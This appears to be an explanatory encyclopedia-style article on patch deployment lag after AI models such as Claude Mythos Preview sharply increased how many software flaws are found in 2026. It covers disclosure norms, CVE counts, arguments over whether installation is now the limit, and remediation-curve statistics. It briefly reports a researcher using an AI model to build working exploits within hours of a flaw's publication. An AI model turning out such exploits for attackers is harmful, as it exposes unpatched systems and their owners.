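# Patch deployment lag when AI finds software vulnerabilities faster than owners fix them

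## How a software flaw gets from discovery to an installed fix

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets an attacker do something a computer's owner did not allow, such as read private files or take over the machine. The software's maintainer or vendor, meaning the people or company who write it, can remove the flaw by releasing a changed version, called a patch or fix. Each owner, meaning each person or organisation that runs a copy of the software, then has to install the fix, and an attacker can still use the flaw on each computer until it is installed there. Patch deployment lag is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on a given system.

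Finding software flaws used to be slow work for a small number of specialists. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that finds flaws and works out attacks on them better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic held the model back from general release. Through Project Glasswing, announced the same day, it gave the model to companies and open-source groups that maintain widely used software, so they could find and fix their own flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read and reuse, and volunteers maintain much of it. By October new flaws were entering the main public catalogue at four times the rate of a year earlier. How much these discoveries improve security depends on what happens to a flaw after someone finds it.

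### From the mistake to the repair

In the mid-1990s two common web servers, Apache and NCSA HTTPd, came with a program called phf that let visitors look up names and telephone numbers. It built a command from whatever the visitor typed. Its programmers tried to filter out dangerous input but forgot the new-line character, so a visitor who included one could make the server run any command. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) traced this flaw using the records of the CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that collects reports of break-ins, and the stages it named in the life of a flaw still apply.

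A programmer introduces the flaw, nearly always by accident. Arbaugh and colleagues date its birth from when anyone might be running the software, because a mistake in unreleased software harms no one. The flaw is discovered when somebody realises that the mistake matters for security. That can be years later, and outsiders often cannot date it, because a discoverer who means to use the flaw has no reason to announce it. Jennifer Myers found the phf flaw and posted the details to Bugtraq, a public mailing list, on 5 February 1996. Over the next few weeks, IBM and two emergency-response teams published instructions for correcting it.

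People who find software flaws now more often handle the steps between discovery and repair in private. First, someone reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and makes sure that no fix already exists. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that reviewers, nearly all of them at six outside security firms, checked 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in severity. They confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical, so more than a third of the findings were either false or less serious than the model had estimated.

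The finder then reports the flaw to the maintainer, who fixes the code, tests that the fix breaks nothing else, and releases a new version, usually with a public notice called an advisory. The time from report to release is the repair lag.

Each owner then has to learn that a fix exists, know that the affected software is on its machines, and install the new version, often after testing it. Knowing what software is on a machine can be hard. When attackers exploited a flaw in Log4j in 2021, defenders had to scramble to find out whether they used it before they could plan a response, because the component was buried inside many other programs, as Dontje (2026) recalls in *There's only so much code*. A flaw has a separate deployment lag for each computer running the software, but only one repair lag for each vendor that has to fix its product.

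Within weeks, owners had instructions for correcting the phf flaw. In June 1996 somebody released a script that let people carry out the attack even if they could not have devised it themselves. Reported break-ins rose from August and continued until November 1998, so on some machines the deployment lag was more than two and a half years. Arbaugh and colleagues doubt that owners ever patch every machine at risk. They consider a flaw dead once so few vulnerable systems remain that it no longer matters, which happens partly because old machines go out of service and attackers lose interest.

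### Disclosure, CVE numbers and the KEV catalogue

Myers told everyone about phf at once, owners and attackers alike. The usual practice now is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes the details only after a fix is out or a deadline, customarily 90 days, has passed. Anthropic follows this convention and counts the 90 days from discovery, but if the maintainer finishes early, it publishes about 45 days after the fix. The deadline puts pressure on a maintainer who might otherwise leave the flaw alone, and the 45 days give owners time to install the fix before the details come out. Dontje reports that by October 2026 the pace of discovery had led some in the field to question the whole arrangement.

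A publicly known flaw normally has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, such as CVE-2021-44228 for the one in Log4j. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, the identifier lets people who share information about a flaw be sure they mean the same one. By the program's 25th anniversary, more than 400 organisations in 40 countries had the right to issue identifiers, each within its own field. They included software vendors, open-source projects and research groups.

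A CVE entry records that a flaw exists, whether or not anyone has attacked through it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a much shorter list of flaws that attackers have used, called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets the criteria for listing a flaw. It must have a CVE identifier, there must be reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and owners must have a clear action to take, such as installing an update. Failed attacks count as use, but scanning the internet for vulnerable machines and researchers' demonstrations do not. Because listing requires evidence, the catalogue leaves out flaws that attackers have used without anyone noticing.

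Strictly defined, a zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before a fix exists, so for a time even the quickest owner has nothing to install. Many people use the word more loosely. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) refers to thousands of zero-days, meaning flaws that the software's developers had not known about, whether or not any attacker had used them. Most of those might never meet the strict definition.

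### The window of vulnerability

The period in which a system is open to attack through a known flaw has long been called the window of vulnerability. Arbaugh and colleagues started from the pattern that most people in the field would have expected in 2000, in which break-ins through a flaw begin after its discovery, multiply as word spreads, and dwindle once the vendor releases a patch.

The three flaws they studied did not follow that pattern. Besides phf, they examined flaws in a widely distributed mail server and in BIND, a program that translates internet names into numerical addresses. In all three cases, a fix was available at least a month before victims reported break-ins. Attackers kept succeeding against BIND for about six months and against the other two for a year or more, a difference they attributed to closer care of the machines on which the internet depends. The release of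 a script, more than the disclosure of the flaw, set off the large waves of break-ins. They concluded that owners could have prevented almost all the reported break-ins by installing fixes that already existed.

The result is strong but applies to a narrow set of attacks. The study covers the three flaws with the most reported incidents, and only some victims report incidents, so it mostly describes the favourite tools of unskilled attackers in the late 1990s. The paper concedes that more sophisticated intruders would probably have got in anyway.

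The study also assumes that flaws worth attacking turn up one at a time, which there was little reason to spell out in 2000. Each of its three flaws has its own announcement, attack script and curve of break-ins, and the study describes both attackers and administrators growing bored with one flaw and moving on to the next. It counts a computer as "hardened" when it has every security fix and as vulnerable when it lacks even one. A conscientious owner can keep a machine hardened for most of its life while fixes come out a few at a time. Once they come out by the thousand, the periods of vulnerability overlap, and a machine is hardly ever hardened unless its owner installs each batch almost at once.

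### The counts of 2026

Many of the flaws that surfaced in 2026 had been in the code for years. Mythos Preview's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that Anthropic said automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. By 22 May Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. In June the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). OpenAI had started a similar programme for trusted partners in May.

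The public counts rose with some delay. The all-vendor figures below come from *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a tally by the research group Epoch AI based on CVE Program records. The last column gives the number of flaws in Microsoft's regular monthly release.

| Month | All CVEs, 2025 | All CVEs, 2026 | Microsoft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 4,028 | 5,649 | about 100 (average before June) |
| July | 3,725 | 9,756 | 622 |
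| September | 4,312 | 14,922 | 975 |
| October | 4,235 | 17,001 | 1,415 |
| November | 3,009 | 17,223 | 1,093 |

The number of CVEs for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, according to a count by The Register cited in *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). Epoch AI's figures put it at 106,057 by the end of that month and 109,348 by 5 December, compared with 47,801 for all of 2025. Early in the year FIRST, an association of security response teams, said the most likely total was about 60,000, and told Computer Weekly that there was a one in ten chance of more than 118,000. A later forecast, reported in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), held until September. If November's pace continues, the year's total will exceed 118,000.

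Dontje gives Microsoft's figures for the months before June and for September and October, and Hendrix and Faler give the July figure, a record at the time. Krebs (2026) gives the November count in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* and adds that Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix so many. Childs (2026) counted about 1,090 in *The November 2026 Security Update Review* and wondered whether the exact number still matters. Microsoft's December release is due on the 8th.

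All these totals count the entries that the numbering organisations published in a given month. They lag behind discovery, because someone may have found a flaw under a 90-day disclosure deadline about three months before its entry appeared. They also leave out flaws still awaiting disclosure and those that some maintainers fix without announcing.

A CVE entry also does not always represent a distinct flaw. In *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?*, Jericho (2026) compared the year's CVEs, which he counted as 48,175, with the 44,146 vulnerabilities that VulnDB, a commercial database, recorded for the same year. Jericho concluded that at least 4,000 of the entries did not represent distinct vulnerabilities. Some described flaws from earlier years, and others were duplicates, partly because researchers collect CVE numbers for credit and nobody checks the applications. The team behind the Linux kernel,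 the core of the Linux operating system, has issued its own CVE numbers since 2024 and assigns them freely, reasoning that any bug might turn out to be a security bug.

Habits like these, and the growing number of organisations that may issue CVEs, inflate the long-run trend. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) lists further causes that have little to do with AI, including numbering organisations clearing old backlogs and the growth of software. These factors cannot account for most of a fourfold rise in a year. Epoch AI separately counted only the high and critical flaws from 21 established organisations, such as Microsoft, Google and Apple, and found that June's figure was more than 3.5 times the highest month before the Mythos announcement. Many of the new entries are serious. Of those published in November 2026, 46% were rated high or critical, up from 41% a year before, though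 the organisations that issue the numbers usually set the ratings themselves. Epoch AI acknowledges that part of the surge may come from more people looking for flaws, as well as from better tools.

The totals are a poor measure of danger. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti pointed out to Krebs that when the year's count stood at some 95,000, CISA had added only 217 flaws since January to KEV, its catalogue of exploited flaws. The totals are also a poor guide to an owner's workload, because one monthly Windows update can carry hundreds of fixes. Help Net Security passed on advice that owners plan around the number of different products they run, which drives their work more than the number of flaws does. Teams that maintain code, however, should prepare for roughly double the work.

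## The argument that installation, not discovery, is now the limit

Finding four times as many flaws does not make computers four times as safe if the later steps don't speed up. Many people in the field conclude that patching has become the bottleneck. The more exact term is binding constraint, the stage of a process whose improvement would change the outcome most, while improving the other stages would change it little. Suppose researchers report 100 flaws a month in a program and its maintainer can fix 40. If the researchers double their output, the maintainer still fixes 40, so repair is the binding constraint. If the maintainer then hires enough engineers to fix 300 a month, discovery becomes the constraint.

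Which stage is the limit depends on the outcome being measured. A company that counts the flaws it has removed from its code can stop measuring when it releases a fix. Users care about how many systems attackers can break into and for how long, which also depends on installation.

### From cheap discovery to greater exposure

The argument runs as follows:

1. AI makes discovery cheap for defenders and attackers alike.
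2. A fix protects no system until somebody installs it there.
3. Installation does not speed up when discovery does.
4. Attackers learn about flaws from the fixes, or find the same flaws themselves.
5. Further discovery therefore adds to the exposure of systems in use.

Many people who accept the first four steps do not accept the fifth. The weak claim is that faster deployment now helps defenders more than further discovery does. The middle claim is that further discovery gives them almost nothing, and the strong claim, which is step 5, is that it leaves them worse off. Calling installation the binding constraint means accepting the weak and middle claims, but not necessarily the strong one. Extra doors at a car factory only fill a warehouse, but further discovery can hurt defenders because attackers can use published flaws that owners have not fixed.

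The weak claim depends on premise 2 and the part of premise 4 about attackers using flaws that already have fixes. Arbaugh and colleagues found in 2000 that attackers did this, so the weak claim may have been true long before AI could find flaws.

The middle claim, that extra discovery achieves almost nothing, needs a strong version of premise 3. Owners must be able to install only a limited number of fixes a month, so that each new fix delays another. If each fix instead takes two months to install, however many there are, then doubling discovery doubles the number of flaws removed, each two months late. That is a gain unless attackers nearly always exploit the flaws before the fixes are installed. Where a single update carries hundreds of fixes, as Microsoft's does, extra flaws may add little work for the owner.

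The strong claim needs premises 2, 3 and 4, and also a comparison with leaving the flaw unfound. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 machines run a program with a flaw nobody has noticed. If a defender finds it, the maintainer publishes a fix, 700 owners install it in time, and attackers who have studied the fix break into the other 300. If no defender finds it, an attacker may, and could then break into all 1,000. Leaving the flaw unfound leads to fewer expected break-ins only if the chance of an attacker finding and using it this way is below 30%. Premise 1 makes the whole problem urgent, but it also weakens the strong claim, because easier discovery for attackers raises that chance.

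### Who holds which claim

In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that progress in software security used to depend on how quickly flaws could be found, and is now "limited by how quickly we can verify, disclose, and patch" those that AI finds. Verifying a flaw, disclosing it, and writing the patch all come before installation. The company also considers slow installation dangerous, because models like Mythos Preview make it cheaper to attack during the delay. It expects this danger to last for an "interim period", until developers routinely use such models to catch flaws before release.

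Anthropic also offers some evidence against premise 3, reporting that vendors are rolling out patched software much more quickly. It cites a Palo Alto Networks release with over five times the usual number of patches, and says Oracle is finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Both examples concern the supply of fixes and don't show whether customers install them any sooner.

Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that installation is the limit. They wrote that "the speed of producing fixes does not currently act as a bottleneck" for most systems, and noted that vendors had met Google Project Zero's deadline for about 97% of the flaws it reported. They wrote this in August 2025, before Mythos Preview, so their view of how fast fixes are produced may be out of date.

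Murphy and Stone base their main argument on the difference between leading-edge and trailing-edge organisations. Leading-edge organisations, such as Google, spend heavily on security and can change quickly. Trailing-edge ones depend on old software, have too few security staff and install fixes slowly. Garfinkel and Dafoe had earlier suggested that as attackers and defenders both invest more, attackers gain at first and defenders later, because a system has a finite number of flaws and a defender who searches hard enough can find them all. Murphy and Stone object that this assumes defenders respond to danger by investing, and many do not. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

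They think this neglect has been fairly rational, because skilled attackers were scarce and most badly defended firms escaped their notice. AI removes that protection by doing work that used to need an expert, letting unskilled people attack, and making attackers harder to trace, so firms that were once not worth the trouble become targets. It also shortens the time from a flaw's publication to a working attack. One of the pair used Claude Sonnet 3.5, the published descriptions and the code's change history to build working attacks for several serious flaws within hours.

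The longest example is Equifax, a US credit agency. On 6 March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. Equifax began patching immediately and finished within days, but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application on 13 May, went unnoticed until 30 July, and took records on about 148 million Americans. Years earlier an internal audit had recommended automatic patching and a full inventory of systems, but the company had not followed the advice.

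Murphy and Stone accept that AI can help defenders write fixes, review code, track their machines and spot intruders. They doubt that trailing-edge firms will benefit soon, since each would have to fit the tools to its own unusual systems with staff it does not have. This is a good argument for the weak claim about those firms, but it does not support the strong claim, because the danger comes largely from attackers' use of AI and would remain if defenders stopped looking for flaws.

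The credit-rating agency Moody's reached a similar view in *AI is uncovering software bugs faster than firms can patch them* (2026) in March, shortly before the Mythos announcement. It used data on more than 9,000 organisations that it rates. For flaws first detected in the previous two years, the median time to disappear from these organisations' networks was 87 days if the flaw was in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and 107 days if it was not. Moody's also cited the security firm Flashpoint, which put the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known use by attackers at 745 days in 2020 and 44 days in 2025. Moody's concluded that the gap was widening and that, "without corresponding improvements in patching capacity", AI discovery would add to defenders' workloads.

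Flashpoint's average can only cover flaws that attackers used, which are a small minority, so comparing it with the 107 days for other flaws is misleading. Moody's gives remediation times for a single period, so its only evidence that the gap is widening is that attackers got faster. Owners dealt with flaws used in ransomware attacks in a median of 59 days, which suggests they can move faster on flaws they know to be dangerous. Premise 3 is too rigid if it rules this out.

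The agency's remedy is for developers to use AI to check code as they write it, which is, in effect, more discovery, done earlier. A flaw that a developer catches before release never needs a patch, so the argument applies only to software already in use.

Fewer people openly support the strong claim. Doug Britton, an executive at the security company RunSafe, came close to it in July in Federal News Network's *AI is about to overwhelm cyber defenses for one simple reason*. Britton predicted that the "pool of exploitable vulnerabilities available to attackers will get larger", and recommended technology that makes whole classes of flaws harder to exploit, which is the kind of product RunSafe sells. Discovery adds to the pool of known flaws, but those flaws already existed, and Britton does not consider how many of them attackers would have found anyway.

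Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Its engineers wrote in April, in *The zero-days are numbered*, that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." An attacker needs only one flaw and can spend months of expert labour looking for it, but no defender can search an entire program that thoroughly. Once a machine can find every flaw an expert can, defenders can use it to find and remove those flaws. Mozilla believes that Firefox has a finite number of flaws and that it will be able to find them all, though it concedes that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand.

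The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed on one condition: "Assuming the defenders can patch, and push those patches out to users quickly". Whether they can is the point in dispute, and the answer varies greatly by type of software.

### Firefox, wolfSSL and a device that nobody can update

The argument largely holds for Firefox. Version 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws across all its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code, while others sorted reports, tested the fixes and managed the releases. The engineers describe a system for discovering flaws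 as "necessary but not sufficient".

Mozilla then released the 271 fixes together. It distributes Firefox directly, and the desktop browser updates automatically by default, so most users only had to restart it. The 271 flaws share just three CVE entries with other flaws that Mozilla found in-house, so a count of CVEs would barely reflect them.

Until early 2026, discovery was the main limit on Firefox's security. When AI found more flaws, the engineers fixed more than ten times as many as before. By April they were working long days, and the strain had shifted to repair. Installation still mattered, though less. Mozilla ordinarily keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. One reader commented under Schneier's post that it had reminded them to update Firefox on an Android phone.

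The middle claim is therefore false for Firefox, although the gain is hard to measure. Mozilla rates many flaws as high severity because they cause certain kinds of crash, generally without testing whether an attacker could exploit them. An attacker also usually has to combine several flaws to escape the sandbox, the sealed-off process in which the browser runs each website.

wolfSSL is a library, a piece of ready-made code that other programs use, in this case to encrypt connections. Manufacturers have built it into routers, household gadgets and military systems, about five billion devices and apps in all, according to Hackread's *wolfSSL Vulnerability Hits IoT, Routers and Military Systems, Update to 5.9.1 Now*. Mythos Preview discovered that the library failed to make certain checks on certificates, the digital documents with which websites and devices prove their identity. An attacker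 could forge one and, as Anthropic warned, run a fake bank website that looked perfectly legitimate. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *wolfSSL security advisory (AV26-344)* (2026) lists the flaw, CVE-2026-5194, as critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

The flaw in wolfSSL was harder to find than to fix. The library's developer, also called wolfSSL, was already spending thousands of dollars a month on tests with other AI models, but none of them found what Mythos Preview did. The company records that the fix took one day, and it released the corrected version, 5.9.1, on 8 April.

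But the company cannot put that version into anyone's router. Each manufacturer has to adopt it, rebuild the device's software, test the result and publish an update before owners can install it. Murphy and Stone describe the same delay in 2014 with Heartbleed, a flaw in a similar library called OpenSSL. People who ran ordinary web servers upgraded quickly, but those who had bought products with a web server inside, such as industrial control systems, waited weeks for the maker's update, or never received one if the maker had gone out of business.

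The volunteers who run Debian, a version of the Linux operating system that includes wolfSSL, saw no reason to rush. They had classed the flaw as a minor issue, and in late May Debian's *CVE-2026-5194* page still showed three releases as vulnerable, with a fix only in the versions under development. Red Hat, which sells another version of Linux, had scored the flaw 10 out of 10, Hackread reported. Debian may be right about its own users, since the flaw affects only copies of the library that support particular combinations of signature methods.

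For wolfSSL, the stage most worth improving is the manufacturer's, between the maintainer's fix and the owner's installation. A faster fix would have saved a few hours, and even the most diligent router owner could do nothing until the manufacturer acted. The manufacturer's work looks like deployment to the library's maker, but to the owner it is part of the repair. The claim that installation is the limit is therefore wrong here if it means that owners are slow.

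If a manufacturer writes a sensor's software permanently into the chip, no fix can ever reach it, and premises 2 and 3 hold in their most extreme form. Yet calling installation the binding constraint is little use here, because nobody can improve it. The owner can only replace the sensor, disconnect it or put a firewall in front of it. Discovery still has some value, because it gives the owner a reason to do one of these things and lets the manufacturer correct the next model. If the owner can do none of them, publishing the flaw helps only attackers, and the strong claim is true for that device. Even then, the harm comes from publication, because a flaw that its finder keeps secret exposes nobody unless it leaks.

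Finders can rarely make that choice separately for each device. Hackread warns that many older routers and appliances containing wolfSSL may never receive the update. The release of version 5.9.1 protected devices whose makers passed it on, but it also showed attackers where to look in the rest. Whether such a release does more good than harm depends on how many devices are in each group and how soon owners install the fix when they can.

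## How long owners take to install fixes

A remediation curve plots the share of affected systems still unfixed against the number of days since some starting event. It describes how fast owners install fixes better than the single number security companies usually report, such as a median of 43 days, because within the same company some machines update overnight and others stay vulnerable for years. Much of the disagreement between published figures comes from differences in the starting event and in which systems are counted.

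### The remediation curve

The simplest version assumes that every unfixed system has the same small chance, β, of getting the fix on any given day. The share still unfixed after t days, S(t), then falls quickly at first and more slowly later, because fewer systems remain to fix:

S(t) = exp(−βt)

The half-life, the time it takes half of the systems to get the fix, is ln 2/β, or about 0.69/β. If β is 5% a day, the half-life is about 14 days, so a quarter of the systems remain unfixed after 28 days and an eighth after 42.

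The area under the curve is 1/β, the average number of days a system stays unfixed, which is 20 here. Multiplying this average by the number of systems gives the exposed system-days, so 1,000 systems add up to 20,000. This total is only a rough measure of attackers' opportunity, because it counts a day on a forgotten test machine the same as a day on a bank's web server.

Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* applies the measure to real flaws, using records from customers of the company's software for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. One example is Follina, a flaw in a Microsoft diagnostic tool that attackers could trigger with a Word document. The average organisation had about 400 affected machines. Attackers were using the flaw 30 days before it became public, which accounts for about 12,000 system-days. Qualys estimates that half the machines were fixed by day 23 after disclosure.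 Those 23 days added 6,200 system-days, and the period after them added 14,600. If the number of unfixed machines had fallen exponentially with a 23-day half-life, the total after disclosure would have been about 13,300 system-days instead of 20,800.

The excess comes from the slow end of the curve, where the simple model fails. Real systems do not all have the same β.

### Two populations that look alike at day 90

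Suppose that in population A every system has a half-life of 43 days. Population B is a mixture, in which 70% of systems have a half-life of 10 days and the other 30% have one of 300 days. Its curve is the weighted sum of two exponentials:

S(t) = 0.7 × 2^(−t/10) + 0.3 × 2^(−t/300)

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Half of systems fixed by | day 43 | about day 17 |
| Unfixed at day 30 | 62% | 37% |
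| Unfixed at day 90 | 23% | 25% |
| Unfixed at day 365 | 0.3% | 13% |
| Average days exposed per system | 62 | 140 |

Population A's median time to install a fix is two and a half times as long as B's. At day 90, about a quarter of the systems in each population are still unpatched. After a year, almost all of A's systems are patched, but one in eight of B's is not. Over the full rollout, B's systems spend more than twice as many days exposed to attack as A's.

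The slow 30% account for 130 of B's 140 days of exposure. Halving the fast group's half-life would lower the median from 17 days to about 9, but would reduce exposure by less than 4%. Halving the slow group's half-life would reduce exposure by nearly half, but would lower the median by less than a day. A security team that wants a better median therefore has an incentive to work on the fast group, even though working on the slow group would reduce exposure far more.

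If 5% of systems never get the fix, the unpatched share levels off at 5%, and cumulative exposure keeps growing until someone retires those machines.

### Curves from real companies

Measured curves look much more like B than A. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the US telecommunications company, tracked flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities from the day a patch became available. Owners took around 55 days to remove half of them, and about 8% were still open after a year. An exponential curve with a 55-day half-life would have left only 1% open by then. Patching also hardly picked up until after day 30, which doesn't fit an exponential either. Verizon called this the optimist's view, because every company in the sample could afford to hire a firm to manage its vulnerabilities.

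The largest published data set is the one Qualys prepared for Verizon's 2026 report. It contains 1.01 billion records from November 2021 to October 2025, each covering one flaw on one machine, and includes only flaws listed in CISA's catalogue. The table gives the share still open, where time is measured from the date CISA added the flaw to the catalogue.

| Days after listing | Year to Oct 2022 | Year to Oct 2023 | Year to Oct 2024 | Year to Oct 2025 |
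|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

The half-life in the last column lengthens at every step, whereas in a simple exponential it would stay constant. Between day 7 and day 28, owners closed cases fast enough to halve the remaining number in 22 days. The half-life was 82 days from day 28 to day 91, 147 days from then to day 182, and 317 days for the second half of the year. The early and late values are not far from the 10 and 300 days of population B.

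This can happen without any owner losing interest, because quick owners finish and leave the count, so slow owners make up a growing share of those left. Interpolating between the points in the last column suggests that about half of the first year's system-days came after day 91, by which time four-fifths of the cases were closed.

The final year was worse than the year before at every milestone, and its curve was roughly the same as the one from two years earlier. Owners may have slowed down, or CISA may have listed flaws that were harder to fix, since it adds different flaws to the catalogue each year. The far end of each curve is also slightly too favourable, because flaws that CISA added late in a period were observed for less time.

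### What Verizon's 43 days measure

The best-known patching finding in Verizon's 2026 report, published in May, is much gloomier than the Qualys curve. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, the study covered more than 13,000 organisations, which fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue that affected them, down from 38% the year before. The median time "for a vulnerability to be fully patched by detection" rose from 32 days to 43. *Verizon DBIR* (Culafi, 2026) reports that organisations partly fixed another 58% of the flaws and left 16% alone.

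The 43-day median must cover only the cases that organisations finished, because only 26% of all cases were fully fixed. A 43-day median for all cases would require at least 50% to be fixed. On that reading, only about 13% of all cases were complete 43 days after detection, and the median for all cases fell after the study ended, if it was reached at all.

The word "fully" also matters because the case here is one flaw across a whole organisation. A company that has repaired 499 of its 500 affected machines still counts as partly fixed, so the measure depends on the slowest machine. If a company has 100 affected machines, each with a 10-day half-life and fixed independently of the others, the median time until the last one is fixed is about 72 days. With 1,000 machines it is about 105 days, even though each machine's half-life is the same.

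The same effect can explain why Verizon's figure is 26% when owners in the Qualys records for the same year had closed 91% of cases by the end of the study. If each machine independently had a 91% chance of getting the fix, an organisation with 15 affected machines would have about one chance in four of fixing them all. Real machines are not independent, because one administrator or update system often manages many of them, so this calculation only illustrates how both figures can be true.

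The rise from 32 days to 43 may be overstated, because the two medians may cover different sets of flaws. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) gave a median of 32 days for edge devices, such as firewalls, which sit between a company's network and the internet. GreyNoise, a firm that monitors attacks across the internet, put the median for all flaws in CISA's catalogue at 38 days in its summary of the same report. If the 43 days also cover the whole catalogue, the like-for-like increase would be five days rather than eleven. GreyNoise's figure may be an error, since it also gives 38 as the percentage of these flaws fully fixed, and Verizon may have recalculated the earlier median.

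The drop from 38% to 26% is better evidence that patching got worse. GreyNoise's percentage for the whole catalogue matches the one Verizon used for comparison, and the Qualys curve moved in the same direction. Qualys supplied data to Verizon, so their results are not fully independent.

These figures all come from before the surge in AI-discovered flaws. Verizon's data end in October 2025 and predate the latest frontier models, according to the company's announcement, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). The most recent Qualys figures stop in December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Verizon keeps to its schedule, its 2027 report will be its first to cover a year in which discovery surged.

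### Which clock, and which cases

Few studies can measure deployment lag from the day the vendor releases the fix. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes a framework that uses nine dates in a flaw's life, from its introduction to the installation of a fix. It defines an organisation's exposure as the time between the vendor's fix and its installation. The framework's designers tested it on flaws whose dates they knew first-hand, and noted that vendors and coordinators seldom publish such dates.

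Researchers measure the lag from whichever date they have. Counting from the day CISA lists a flaw shows how quickly owners respond to an official warning, which may come long after the fix. In the year to October 2025, owners had dealt with 12% of the Qualys cases before the listing. Some researchers instead count from the day a scanner first detects the flaw on a machine. This shows how fast a team acts on flaws it can see, but leaves out any time before the machine was scanned. For the old application that Equifax overlooked in 2017, the count would not have started until somebody found the application.

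The choice of clock and cases can change the answer almost tenfold, even though all the figures below concern flaws in CISA's catalogue.

| Source | Clock starts at | Cases included | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualys, year to October 2025 | detection | closed cases only | 9 days |
| Qualys, same records | CISA listing | closed cases only | 13 days |
| Qualys, same records | CISA listing | all cases | about 17 days (estimated from the curve) |
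| Verizon 2026, as reported by CyberScoop | detection | flaws fixed throughout an organisation | 43 days |
| Verizon, 2024 report | release of patch | all cases | about 55 days |
| Moody's, 2026 | detection | flaws on rated organisations' networks | 87 days |

The 9-day median from detection to closure deserves the most suspicion because it covers only closed cases and cannot show a slowdown among those still open. If a team gave up on its hardest machines entirely, its median would improve. The Qualys report makes the same criticism of conventional metrics. Yet Abbasi (2026), who heads threat research at Qualys, relies on this median in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. He argues that because it was 9 days in both of the last two years, defenders worked as fast as ever in 2025 and the curve worsened only because they had more to fix. The Qualys report's other median, counted from CISA's listing,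 rose from 10 days to 13.

Abbasi may still be right about the cause, although the 9-day median is not enough evidence to decide either way. The number of cases rose by 78% in a year, so a team could close more cases than ever and still leave a larger share open.

The Qualys report also gives two different figures for the share of critical flaws still open about 90 days after listing. The main text, which uses calendar years, puts it at about 12% in 2025. The appendix, for the year to October, puts it at 20.6% on day 91. Qualys warns that its two ways of dividing the years give slightly different numbers, but a two-month shift could hardly explain so large a difference. The main text may cover a narrower set of cases. The exact percentages matter less than the fact that the curve flattens in both.

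In each of the four years, between 58% and 63% of the Qualys cases were still open a week after detection. runZero, a company that maps the devices on networks, quotes Verizon's suggestion that this may be the "speed of light" for fixing vulnerabilities, meaning a theoretical limit. The similarity of the four figures suggests that companies' present methods limit how fast they can fix vulnerabilities, but it doesn't rule out a faster method, and some kinds of machine are already fixed much faster than average.

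### Laptops, servers and network equipment

Qualys broke down 52 heavily attacked flaws by the kind of system they affected. On endpoints, meaning the laptops and desktop computers that people work on, the median time to close a flaw was consistently under 14 days, even where a flaw had produced more than 12 million cases. Companies have automatic tools for updating these machines. The servers and network equipment behind them took far longer:

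| Flaw | Affected system | Median days to close |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-27532 | Veeam backup software | 116 |
| CVE-2023-21839 | WebLogic, which runs business applications | 125 |
| An authentication flaw | F5 network equipment | 231 |
| A flaw in IOS XE | Cisco routers and switches | 232 |

Qualys chose the 52 flaws because it had complete records of when attackers first used them, so the sample leans towards well-known flaws. If anything, the publicity probably led owners to install these fixes sooner.

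The average time to install a fix can be far above the median even for a single flaw. Spring4Shell was a flaw in a toolkit that programmers use to build business applications. Half of the affected systems had a fix within 49 days, but the average was 266 days. That is 5.4 times the median, compared with 1.44 times in an exponential population and about eight times in population B. The gap means that a minority of Spring4Shell systems went unpatched for a very long time, as one would expect when programmers have built a component into many different applications.

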